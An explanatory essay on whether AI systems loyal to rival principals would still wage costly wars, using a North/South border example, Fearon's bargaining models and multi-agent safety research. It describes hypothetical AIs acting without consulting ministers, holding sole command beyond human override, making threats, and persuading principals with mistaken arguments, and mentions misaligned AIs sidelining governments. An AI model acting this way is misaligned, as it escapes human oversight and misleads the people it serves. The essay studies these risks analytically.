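# Would AI systems loyal to rival principals still fight each other?

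## What does it mean for an AI to be aligned to one side of a dispute?

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people want. Most of it concerns a single system that takes instructions from one person or organisation. But governments, firms and individuals each have their own AI systems, and often want incompatible things. A smaller body of work is about what happens when these systems deal with one another on their users' behalf, and in particular whether they would settle their users' disputes or fight over them.

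Suppose two states, North and South, both claim a strip of land along their border. Each government has an AI system that reads its intelligence reports, recommends moves, drafts offers to the other side and directs drones within limits that ministers set. Each system does exactly what its government wants. Neither has aims of its own or hides anything from its ministers. Both systems are aligned in the usual sense of the word, but the states still dispute the strip. If every rival had a system like this, would there be fewer catastrophic wars than if the systems pursued their own aims, or would there be about as many, or more?

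Parts of this case already exist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that groups of AI agents recommend actions to commanders in battle. It points to the planning tools of Palantir, a US software company.

### Principals and loyalty

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics, where a principal hands decisions over to an agent, as shareholders do to managers or voters to their representatives. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies both terms to AI. The principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. In the border case, each government is a principal and its AI system is its delegate, meaning an agent, human or machine, that bargains or fights in the principal's place.

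Different parts of a government can have different priorities. The army, for example, may want the strip more than the finance ministry does. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat an institution as a single party if it is organised well enough for an AI system to model it as one human. They do not specify when an institution meets this condition.

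In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later settled on the name "intent alignment". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. The standard example is a system that wants the future to contain a great many paperclips while people want humanity to flourish.

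This definition concerns an AI's motive, not its competence or the morality of its goals. If South's AI mistakes a supply convoy for an invasion and orders a strike that horrifies South's ministers, it is still aligned because it was trying to do what they wanted. An AI that helps a government expel everyone who lives on the strip is also intent-aligned if that is what the government wants.

Some writers use "alignment" in a broad sense that includes doing good, though according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* the narrow sense, which leaves that out, has become more common. Two systems aligned in the broad sense would have little to fight over, because both would pursue the good of everyone on both sides of a border dispute. They might still disagree about facts or get in each other's way. But a government in such a dispute would pay for alignment in the narrow sense.

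### Which conflicts matter

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, defines "conflict" very broadly. It covers any outcome among parties with partly clashing interests that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could gain from a change without anyone else losing. Lawsuits and overfishing both count as conflict under this definition.

Costly conflict, a slightly stricter notion, is an outcome for which some available alternative would have been better for every party. Suppose North and South fight for six months, lose ten thousand soldiers each and end with a border along the river. A treaty on the first day that drew the same border would have left both governments better off, so the war was costly conflict. If North instead wins more from the war than South would ever have conceded in a treaty, and North thinks the gain was worth the deaths, the war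 may not be costly in this sense, though it can still be a catastrophe for the people who live there.

An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out after the target refuses to give in. For example, North's AI might warn that it will shut down South's power grid unless South withdraws its border posts. North hopes that South gives in, because then the grid stays up and the threat has done almost no harm. If South refuses and North shuts down the grid, the border stays where it was, South loses its electricity, and North has used up a weapon and invited retaliation.

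The remaining distinction is between endorsed and unendorsed conflict. A conflict is endorsed if the principal would have approved it on reflection when it deployed the AI, and unendorsed if not. If North's cabinet would have accepted a week of skirmishes for the strip, and its AI fights them, the conflict is endorsed. If instead each AI announces a line that the other side must not cross, the lines overlap, and both capitals end up being bombed, the conflict is almost certainly unendorsed, even though each AI was trying at every step to serve its government. The test is vague, since what a cabinet would approve after careful thought depends on who does the thinking and for how long. It is still useful, because a loyal AI will help fight a war that its principal wants, not prevent it.

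### Two loyal AIs are not loyal to each other

North and South each want to hold the strip. An AI that faithfully adopts North's preferences will therefore disagree with one that faithfully adopts South's about who should hold it. So two AIs can each be perfectly aligned with their principals without being aligned with each other. But the AIs will still share the preferences that the governments share, such as preferring a treaty to a ruined capital.

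*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" problems from "horizontal" ones. Alignment is a vertical problem, in which one party is clearly in charge and the machine should want what that party wants. Bargaining between North and South is a horizontal problem, because there are several principals and the preferences of each should count. Solving the vertical problem gives the human and the machine a pure common interest, but it leaves the horizontal problem unchanged.

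In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers who study groups of AI agents use "alignment" to mean agreement between the agents' objectives, while AI safety researchers use it to mean agreement between an AI and human intentions. In their example, AI agents for an aid organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics provider have to deliver medical supplies together after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but the aid organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company cares about cost and its contracts. Each agent could be perfectly loyal to its principal, and they would still have to haggle over airspace and routes.

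LaCroix would describe the border case differently. LaCroix counts divergence among the people who use an AI system or are affected by it as one of three sources of misalignment, along with badly specified objectives and unequal information. LaCroix could therefore call North's AI misaligned with respect to South. The label changes nothing about the drones, but it is a good reminder to specify whom an "aligned AI" is aligned with.

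Loyal AIs won't necessarily fight, because in very few disputes is every gain for one side a loss for the other. Dafoe and colleagues believe real disputes resemble the simplest possible games, in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four results. They cite a catalogue of 144 such games, and in the overwhelming majority the players share at least some interest. North and South both lose if the strip becomes a minefield, and loyal AIs would see that as clearly as anyone. They might also find settlements that diplomats miss, or monitor an agreement once it is signed. Whether these advantages are enough depends on why wars happen among parties that would all gain from a deal. Political scientists mostly attribute such wars to private information and to promises that the other side has no reason to trust.

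### Three claims about alignment and conflict

Someone who warns that alignment will not stop AI systems from fighting may mean that alignment does not remove the risk, that it does not change the risk, or that it raises the risk. These are different claims. Write C for a catastrophic conflict between AI systems, and compare a world where the rivals' AIs are aligned with their principals to one where they are misaligned:

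- Alignment does not remove the risk: P(C | aligned) > 0.
- Alignment does not change the risk: P(C | aligned) = P(C | misaligned).
- Alignment raises the risk: P(C | aligned) > P(C | misaligned).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that North and South have a 10% chance of a catastrophic war over the next twenty years if both AIs are misaligned. If loyal AIs would lower that to 2%, alignment would not remove the risk but would cut it by four fifths, which would be an excellent reason to work on alignment. If the chance would stay at 10%, alignment would make no difference to the risk of war, whatever its other benefits. If it would rise to 15%, alignment research would have the side effect of making war more likely, and somebody ought to be working on that.

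One plausible route to war between loyal AIs is enough to show that alignment does not remove the risk. Many loyal generals and ambassadors have served states that went to war. The analogy is incomplete because AI systems may be able to prove their intentions or make binding commitments in ways that ambassadors never could. The argument therefore also needs some reason to think these methods would sometimes fail, but that is still not much to show.

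Showing that alignment does not change the risk is much harder. It would require comparing the same disputes and the same capabilities while varying only the AIs' loyalty. Finding one cause of war that operates among loyal AIs is not enough, because all the important causes would have to operate about equally whether or not the AIs were loyal, or the differences would have to cancel out. There is no obvious reason to expect either. The claim is most plausible for causes that have little to do with what an AI wants, such as uncertainty about the other side's strength.

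Alignment could create or strengthen some causes of conflict. For example, an AI that cares about what its principal cares about gives an extortionist something to threaten, and a government may give more weapons and authority to a system it trusts. To show that alignment raises the overall risk, one also needs some reason to think that these causes outweigh whatever risk alignment removes, which is harder.

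The answer also depends on what loyal AIs are compared with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that handing decisions to advanced AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. That warning is relevant when comparing a world with such agents to a world without them, but not when comparing loyal systems to misaligned ones, which are just as fast. There are also mixed cases, in which North's AI is loyal and South's is not. And a low risk of conflict between AIs doesn't make people safe, since two misaligned systems could make peace with each other and then push both governments aside.

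### From one principal to many

The worry took shape at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale. In December 2019 it began publishing Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation, conflict and "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The preface singled out threats made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance. The second kind matters here because an assistant that faithfully helps someone make threats is aligned with that person.

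A later overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk listed five causes of conflict, four of which could operate between AIs aligned with their respective principals. Only the remaining one, a lack of interest in agreement or an outright wish to do harm, might be a failure of alignment. In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued that loyal AIs could fight wars that their own principals do not want.

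A review for the *Alignment Newsletter*, reproduced under the Center on Long-Term Risk preface, argued that the problem did not deserve priority because an AI that simply does not care about people was both a more likely failure and more open to technical work. It made an exception for readers whose ethics puts preventing suffering far above everything else.

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger classified delegation to AI by whether it involved one human or many, and one AI system or many. They found that most technical safety research dealt with one human and one AI system, and argued that this arrangement would not last. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, others will want a share in it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to build their own.

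Critch and Krueger set out two views of what happens then, without choosing between them. Optimists can cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. On this view, people with well-behaved AI systems would coordinate by ordinary political means. Pessimists can cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms, or the First World War, in which weapons had advanced faster than the thinking of the generals who used them. Critch and Krueger conclude only that it is wise to prepare in technical detail before the answer is known.

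A related optimistic view is that people should align the first capable systems and then leave the problem of cooperation to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk overview grants that humans with aligned AI assistants would be better placed to work on cooperation than humans are now. Its best reply is that those early systems would already have to bargain over the design of their successors, and could lock in a bad way of bargaining before anyone had understood it. They might also have very little time. The reply shows that some of the important decisions may come before the systems have worked out how to cooperate, though not that waiting would end badly.

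In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a field called Cooperative AI to study the horizontal problem. Researchers in this field take the parties' preferences as given and look for ways to make the parties jointly better off, so their work starts roughly where alignment to a single principal ends.

By 2025 this point was close to a standard caveat. Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty contributors from universities and AI companies, wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors is not sufficient to prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. The paper also says that capable, aligned agents may produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar. This is a worst-case claim, with no estimate of how often such outcomes would occur. The paper acknowledges that agents can do less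 to improve matters when their principals are bitterly opposed, and that it may be better not to deploy the agents at all in such cases.

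## If war leaves everyone worse off, why would capable AIs fight?

If a war between North and South would end with the border along the river, they could agree to that border at the start and save their soldiers' lives. A good negotiator should notice this, and an AI system more capable than any diplomat should notice it every time. Writers at the Center on Long-Term Risk credit Allan Dafoe with the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the optimistic view that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

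Political scientists have the same puzzle about governments. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders would fight when they know that war is destructive. Two familiar answers are that leaders are irrational, and that they enjoy the spoils of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thought both mattered in practice, but set them aside to see whether war could happen without them. His theory is useful for thinking about AI because a very capable AI should come closer to his idealized leaders than any real cabinet does.

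### The room for a deal

In Fearon's simplest example, two parties have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or go to war. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of taking everything, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than $30, but both would rather have any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 than fight.

More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> of the prize. A prefers any share above p − c<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and B prefers any deal in which A's share is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls the gap between these limits the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

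The result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can like gambling for its own sake. And the prize must be divisible finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. Under these assumptions, the attacker's hope of gaining from a war doesn't explain it, since the attacker could have gained more from a settlement. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't explain much either. To explain a war, we have to identify what kept the two sides from making the deal.

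### Private information

They might fight because both sides expect to win. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. But two rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. Japanese leaders could not simply tell Russia it was mistaken, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

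War can also happen when both sides agree on the odds and one of them is unsure how much the other minds fighting. Let a prize of 100 be at stake, and let each side win a war half the time. War costs A 20, so fighting is worth 30 to A. It costs B either 5 or 35. A considers the two equally likely, and only B knows which is true. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war. (B accepts if it is indifferent.)

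| A demands | If war costs B 5 | If war costs B 35 | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | B accepts and keeps 45 | B accepts and keeps 45 | 55 |
| 85 | B fights, since war is worth 45 | B accepts and keeps 15 | 57.5 |

B would accept a demand of 55 whether it is the stronger or weaker type, but only the weaker B would accept 85. Demanding 85 brings A 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 30 = 57.5 on average, which is more than 55, so A demands 85 and accepts a 50% risk of war. If war comes, A ends up with 30 and B with 45, although an even split would have given them 50 each.

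A makes no error by gambling, because the risky demand has a slightly higher expected payoff given what A knows. A would do better to demand 55 if it thought the chance of facing the weaker B was below 5/11, or about 45%, or if war cost it more than 25. Fearon proves a more general version of the result: when A is unsure of B's costs and A's own costs are low enough, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

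The tougher B cannot solve this problem by telling A that it would lose only 5 in a war, because the weaker B would say the same thing. If A believed it, the weaker B's share would rise from 15 to 45. A therefore learns nothing from the claim and still demands 85. In July 1914, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

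B could instead do something that a weaker B would be afraid to copy, such as mobilising its army. But mobilisation is convincing largely because it creates a real danger of war, so a government may have to raise that risk to show that it is serious.

Non-binding messages can help more when the uncertainty is about intentions. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of language models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Without messages, 65% of games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% when the models could send non-binding messages.

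### Promises that nobody can rely on

Even if A and B know everything about each other, they may have no way to enforce a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would gain from a promise to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust it. They can't build trust over repeated encounters either, because trusting the wrong person once would be fatal.

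This happens, for example, if A and B are competing for the prize of 100, whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, and each side loses 20 in the fighting. Attacking first is then worth 55 to either side. A peaceful split would have to give each of them at least 55 to remove the temptation to attack, but that takes 110 and there is only 100 to share. If the first attacker won only 65% of the time, attacking first would be worth 45, and any split that gave each side at least 45 would hold.

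Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. More plausibly, these advantages shrink the set of deals that will hold, which makes hidden information more dangerous. A rival's growing power creates a similar problem, because the rival cannot easily promise restraint once it is stronger.

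Fearon accepted that stakes that cannot be divided could in principle be a separate cause of war, though he didn't find this explanation very convincing. Two princes cannot both sit on the same throne, and two religious communities may each insist on controlling the whole of a holy site, but the parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

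Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war. Fighting over something indivisible is like holding a destructive lottery. If the prize is worth 100, and each side would win half the time but lose 20 by fighting, war is worth 30 to each and a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 50. Both should prefer the coin toss, but the loser would still have an army and no reason to honour the result, so the underlying problem is commitment. This classification seems right to me, though it doesn't make indivisible things such as holy sites any easier to negotiate over.

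### Incompatible commitments

Firm promises can cause wars too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. A driver can win by throwing their steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. But if both do this at the same moment, neither can swerve and both die, even though their commitments are credible.

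Suppose North and South can each announce a binding demand for 60% of the strip or stay flexible. North's result comes first in each cell:

| | South stays flexible | South commits |
|---|---|---|
| **North stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **North commits** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

If North thinks there is a 40% chance that South will commit, committing is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 to North, and staying flexible is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46. North therefore commits. If South reasons the same way, it commits too, and the result is a war worth 30 to each. Neither side hid its strength or broke a promise. They fight because each made a reasonable but losing bet that the other would stay flexible.

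Fearon's account leaves out miscoordination because it assumes that the parties will settle on a good outcome if a stable one exists. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) drops that assumption and adds miscoordination to the list of causes. Fearon did consider a milder coordination problem, in which each side wants to attack only if it expects the other to attack, but he thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to talk their way out of it. His objection is fair when both sides want the same outcome, but in Chicken they want different ones, and each has a reason to commit before talks begin.

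### How complete is the list?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni believe their list covers every way rational parties can end up in costly conflict, apart from a few implausible cases. They call a party rational if it maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Clifton supports the claim with an informal argument in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of the series that sets out the causes.

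Suppose each party has correctly predicted the other's strategy and neither has private information. A known theorem shows that if they can make commitments conditional on each other's, and can draw lots together, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. If every stable outcome is still wasteful, they must be unable either to commit or to draw lots over something indivisible. Private information can also cause the waste if its owner cannot or will not reveal it. If the parties' predictions are correct, the only other possibility is that they settle on a wasteful stable outcome when a better one was available, which Clifton considers unlikely.

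If at least one party has predicted wrongly, either the parties were trying to reach an efficient outcome but failed to coordinate, as in Chicken, or at least one of them wasn't trying. A rational party might not try if it feared that the other would punish cooperation, but Clifton calls this case implausible.

Powell describes another route to war, in which keeping up an army for decades to deter a rival costs more than fighting the rival once. This fits the list fairly well, since both sides would do better still if they could trust each other to disarm. The list does not cover software faults, misread orders or bad judgement, and it does not show how common each cause would be among AI systems.

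### Putting loyal AIs in the principals' place

If AI systems that share their principals' aims exactly replace A and B in the example with the prize of 100, every number in the table stays the same. A's AI puts the cost of war at 20 because A does, and it doesn't know what war would cost B, though B's AI does. A's AI therefore demands 85, and there is a 50% chance of war. Making it more loyal would not make it more cautious, because by demanding 55 it would give up an average of 2.5 that its principal wanted it to win.

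The other causes also remain after the replacement. Two AIs that serve the gunslingers faithfully still have reason to shoot first, and two AIs that serve North and South faithfully may each commit to demanding 60% of the strip. Alignment alone does not remove any of these causes, because they depend on what the parties stand to gain, what they believe and what they can do. Misaligned AIs with the same payoffs, beliefs and options would run the same risk.

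But the replacement holds beliefs and options fixed, and capable AIs could change both. If A's AI could discover B's true cost, it would demand 55 from the tougher B and 85 from the weaker one. There would be no war, and A would average 70. Capable AIs might also be better than governments at proving their intentions or binding themselves. Loyal AIs might therefore fight less often than people do, but the example shows that any improvement would have to come from something other than their loyalty.

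More knowledge doesn't always help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that miscalculation could be especially likely in a crisis if policymakers face huge streams of AI-generated data and have little time to decide. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) use two small games to prove that even a perfectly informed and loyal AI can hurt its principal.

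In one of these games, a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it faces or decline to guess, and a wrong guess is disastrous. Without an AI, the defender declines, the attacker chooses its best move against that, and the defender gets 3. If the defender has an AI that knows the answer and wants exactly what the defender wants, the AI tells the defender, who guesses correctly. But the attacker anticipates this and switches to a different move, so the defender gets only 2. In the other game, the AI can prove publicly that the defender is strong. The attacker then treats silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, and the defender's average result falls from 2 to −3.5. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce these results, so the games are little evidence of how often they would occur. In both games, the defender would do better if the AI could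 commit in advance to reveal nothing.

Learning more about a rival can also make war more likely, by showing that no acceptable deal will last. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance, since after a few years each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve. AIs that understood each other completely would still need some way to trust each other's promises.

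More credible promises would help rivals who fight only because each fears the other will strike first, but not rivals who have already irreversibly committed to not backing down. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that credible commitments could even make conflict worse by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands. Clifton points out that AIs may be able to start a destructive war some time before they can inspect each other or design more trustworthy successors. During that period, they might handle these problems little better than people do.

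### Preferences that make war more attractive

So far A and B have cared only about their own share of the prize and their own losses. Some preferences make a party more willing to fight, and Clifton calls these conflict-prone. The main examples are spite, a taste for risk and an unwillingness to forgive.

First, spite shrinks the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would take 20 points from each. War would leave each with 30 on average, so both would accept any split that gives A between 30 and 70. Now suppose each side subtracts half of the other's points from the value of its own. War is then worth 30 − 15 = 15 to each, but a share of 40 is worth only 40 − 30 = 10, so a side that would have accepted 40 now prefers war. Each side refuses anything below about 43, and the range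 of acceptable settlements shrinks from 40 points to about 13. A wrong guess about the other side's limits that would have been harmless before could now start a war.

A taste for risk can leave no division of the prize that both sides prefer to war. Suppose each side wants to win everything so badly that it values half the prize at only a quarter of the whole. An even split is then worth 25 to each, while war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. Any other split gives one side even less. Powell points out that tossing a coin for the whole prize would still be better than war, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Fearon compares a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

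An unforgiving party would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. If two such parties prefer different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to make one. Clifton thinks it unlikely that any party would be so spiteful or unforgiving that conflict would not leave it worse off. But milder spite or unforgivingness is enough to make the other causes of war more dangerous.

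AI systems might pick up spite in training, but a loyal AI can also get it from its principal. If North's cabinet would give up some of the strip to see South suffer, an AI that wants what the cabinet wants will turn down the offers the cabinet would. An AI that ignored the spite would reach more settlements but be less aligned with the cabinet.

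## Would loyal AIs fight wars that their own principals do not want?

A loyal AI about to start a war can ask its principal first. If North's ministers would rather give up the strip than lose their capital, they can say so, and an AI trying to do what they want will back down. So a war the ministers don't want would seem to require a disloyal AI or a freak accident.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in the last part of their 2022 series that intent alignment may not be enough to prevent conflict that the AIs' principals would not endorse. They accept that alignment would remove some causes of war. For example, an AI that learns an unintended preference for conflict from its training data is misaligned, and ordinary alignment research should deal with the problem. Their argument is about the causes that would remain.

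A conflict counts as endorsed if the principal would have approved of it when deploying the AI. The test uses that date because, by the time war breaks out, the ministers may be dead, or a year of bad advice may have left them willing to approve almost anything.

### The fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to work out what has to go wrong before, say, a reactor overheats. They put the accident at the top and its causes underneath, joined by "and" if all of them must occur and by "or" if any one is enough.

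At the top of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's tree is unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned AIs. Two conditions joined by "and" lie underneath. One is that the AIs lack some ability they need in order to cooperate, or have misunderstood what their principals want in matters that affect cooperation. The other is that consulting the principals does not prevent the conflict. The chance of an unendorsed war is therefore

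P(war) = P(failure of ability or understanding) × P(consultation doesn't stop it | such a failure).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a failure of ability or understanding will put North and South on course for war, and that consultation would miss one such case in ten. The chance of an unendorsed war is then 2%. But the two conditions may well occur together, because a crisis that pushes an AI into a hasty decision also leaves ministers little time to correct it. If consultation fails half the time in such crises, the chance is 10%. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni offer no estimates and conclude only that both conditions may sometimes hold. Their conclusion supports the claim that alignment does not remove the risk of war, but it does not show how much alignment would reduce that risk.

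A failure on one side can be enough to cause a war. If North's AI wrongly believes that its ministers would rather fight than accept a reasonable offer, the two countries can end up at war even if South's AI does everything right. A war over clashing binding demands requires both AIs to have made a commitment, so either cabinet could have prevented it by telling its AI to stay flexible.

### Why asking the principal may not help

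Consultation can prevent a war only if the AI asks its principal, the principal answers in time, the answer is sound, and the AI can act on it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give reasons why each of these conditions might not be met.

The AI may be overconfident and not ask its principal because it thinks it already knows the answer. It could still be aligned in the sense Paul Christiano proposed in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is to the principal, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong, as a well-meaning assistant can.

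Suppose South makes North an offer, and North's AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that the ministers would want to accept. North would lose 1,000 points if the AI wrongly refused, and 20 if it waited for the cabinet to meet, because South would use the delay to move more drones to the border. The AI calculates that asking would save 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points on average, which is less than the 20 lost by waiting, so it refuses the offer without asking. If the chance was really 10%, asking would have saved 100 points on average, and the AI should have waited. It was loyal and calculated correctly, but it underestimated the chance that its ministers would want to accept.

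The principal may also be unable to answer. If a missile kills North's cabinet, its AI has nobody to ask whether it should retaliate or make peace. DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that a rule requiring human approval could then do harm. To guard against misalignment, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that would draw threats away from the things its principal valued. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

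Human ministers may decide too slowly. If South's drones can reach North's launchers in four minutes and the cabinet needs an hour to assemble, North's AI must either act without the ministers or risk losing the launchers.

Or the ministers may have given up control on purpose. North could announce that its AI has sole command of the border and that no minister can overrule it. South would then gain nothing by frightening the ministers, just as a driver in Chicken gains nothing by frightening an opponent who has thrown away the steering wheel. But if South refuses to back down, the ministers cannot stop the war.

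Sometimes an AI asks its principals for permission and gets a bad answer. Suppose North's AI advisers spend a year giving the ministers persuasive but mistaken arguments that South is planning to destroy North. When the AI asks for permission to attack, the ministers agree, although the plan would have horrified them when they deployed the system. The advisers need not have intended to mislead them. An AI that sincerely looks for the most convincing case may find arguments that work because of the ministers' weaknesses.

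The last possibility is that the ministers give a sensible answer too late. South's cabinet might tell its AI to promise peace, but North has no reason to believe the promise if the cabinet chose a design years ago that North cannot inspect. Replacing the system could take longer than the crisis lasts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives developers much of the responsibility for avoiding this. Among other things, it proposes that they build separate but compatible systems that do not engage in damaging conflict with one another.

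Governments could deal with some of these problems in advance. In peacetime, North's AI could ask the ministers what they would want if South attacked, if they were dead, or if there were only four minutes to decide. That would help in situations somebody had foreseen. It would help less with overconfidence, since an AI that is sure of the answer may never ask. It would not help with a cabinet that already believes its advisers' mistakes.

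### How the war starts

Consultation is needed only if something else has already gone wrong. For example, an AI may be unable to make a deal that its principal would gladly sign. Intent alignment requires North's AI to serve North, but it does not require that South can check what the AI will do. Building a more transparent system may be slow and difficult, and Clifton warns that a side that stops to do it could fall critically behind. Two governments that want peace may therefore keep using AIs that cannot prove they will honour a truce.

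Rash commitments could also lead to war. North's and South's AIs may both lock in a demand for 60% of the strip because, as DiGiovanni points out, each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each AI could promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But this promise would give its rival a reason to demand more, so an AI may stick to an unconditional demand.

An AI may also misunderstand its principal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni distinguish between preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be, and preferences about how to think through a hard bargaining problem. For example, North's cabinet might want to debate what division would be fair before it commits to any demand. An AI that knows exactly how much land the cabinet wants could still go wrong by skipping the debate.

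An AI that underestimates how bad a war would be for its principals may reject a deal they would accept. Suppose the strip is worth 100 and each side has an even chance of winning it. The harm from war would be 35 for North, so fighting is worth 50 − 35 = 15 to its ministers. South offers North a share worth 30, which the ministers would accept. But North's AI thinks they are more hawkish than they are and puts the harm at only 5, so it values fighting at 45 and rejects the offer. The war leaves North with 15 on average, half of what South offered.

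An AI could easily make this mistake if it learns what people want from how they behave. Clifton notes that biases can make people act more aggressively than they would endorse, and that an AI may fail to correct for this. Behaviour in negotiations is especially hard to interpret because it depends on what each person expects the other to do. A minister who once turned down 45% of the strip may have been willing to fight for more, or may have expected South to offer half the next morning. An AI that wrongly assumes the first will be too willing to go to war.

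### Is this a failure of alignment after all?

A critic can reply that these are all failures of competence or design. If North's AI blunders into a war that its ministers don't want, a broad enough definition of alignment would not count it as aligned. On this view, solving alignment would prevent AIs from starting wars that their principals don't want.

Whether this is right depends on a distinction that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni borrow from Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). Hubinger uses three definitions:

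- An AI is impact aligned if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.
- An AI is intent aligned if the best possible policy for the objective it appears to pursue would be impact aligned. Roughly, it would do nothing terrible if it never made mistakes.
- An AI is capability robust if it pursues that objective well after deployment, including in situations unlike those it met in training.

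Hubinger argues that intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment. If the "we" in the definition of impact alignment means the principal, it rules out an AI starting a war that its principal would judge catastrophic. So the critic is right about impact alignment, but Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni claim only that intent alignment is not enough without the right capabilities.

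A well-meaning AI can make many kinds of terrible mistakes. Christiano's list includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The important question is whether an AI that is trying to serve its principal would acquire the missing abilities anyway, as part of becoming more capable.

Developers would probably often fix an AI's tendency to reject good offers, because governments and firms don't want negotiators that do this. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni counts lawsuits and algorithmic trading as bargaining, along with diplomacy between national AI projects. Developers could therefore learn from thousands of small disputes before an AI had to handle a dangerous one. But a lawsuit offers little practice in making irreversible commitments under threat of war, and an AI that mishandles such a threat may not get a second attempt.

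In an agenda from April 2026, DiGiovanni is fairly optimistic about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side better off, however they would have bargained without the change. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use them by default, but that hasty commitments by early AIs or by people could rule them out. DiGiovanni also reports that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about the idea, even with a lot of background material, but calls this evidence anecdotal and thinks the range of tasks models can help with might soon grow quickly. The models' poor performance is therefore weak evidence about the systems that would fight a future war.

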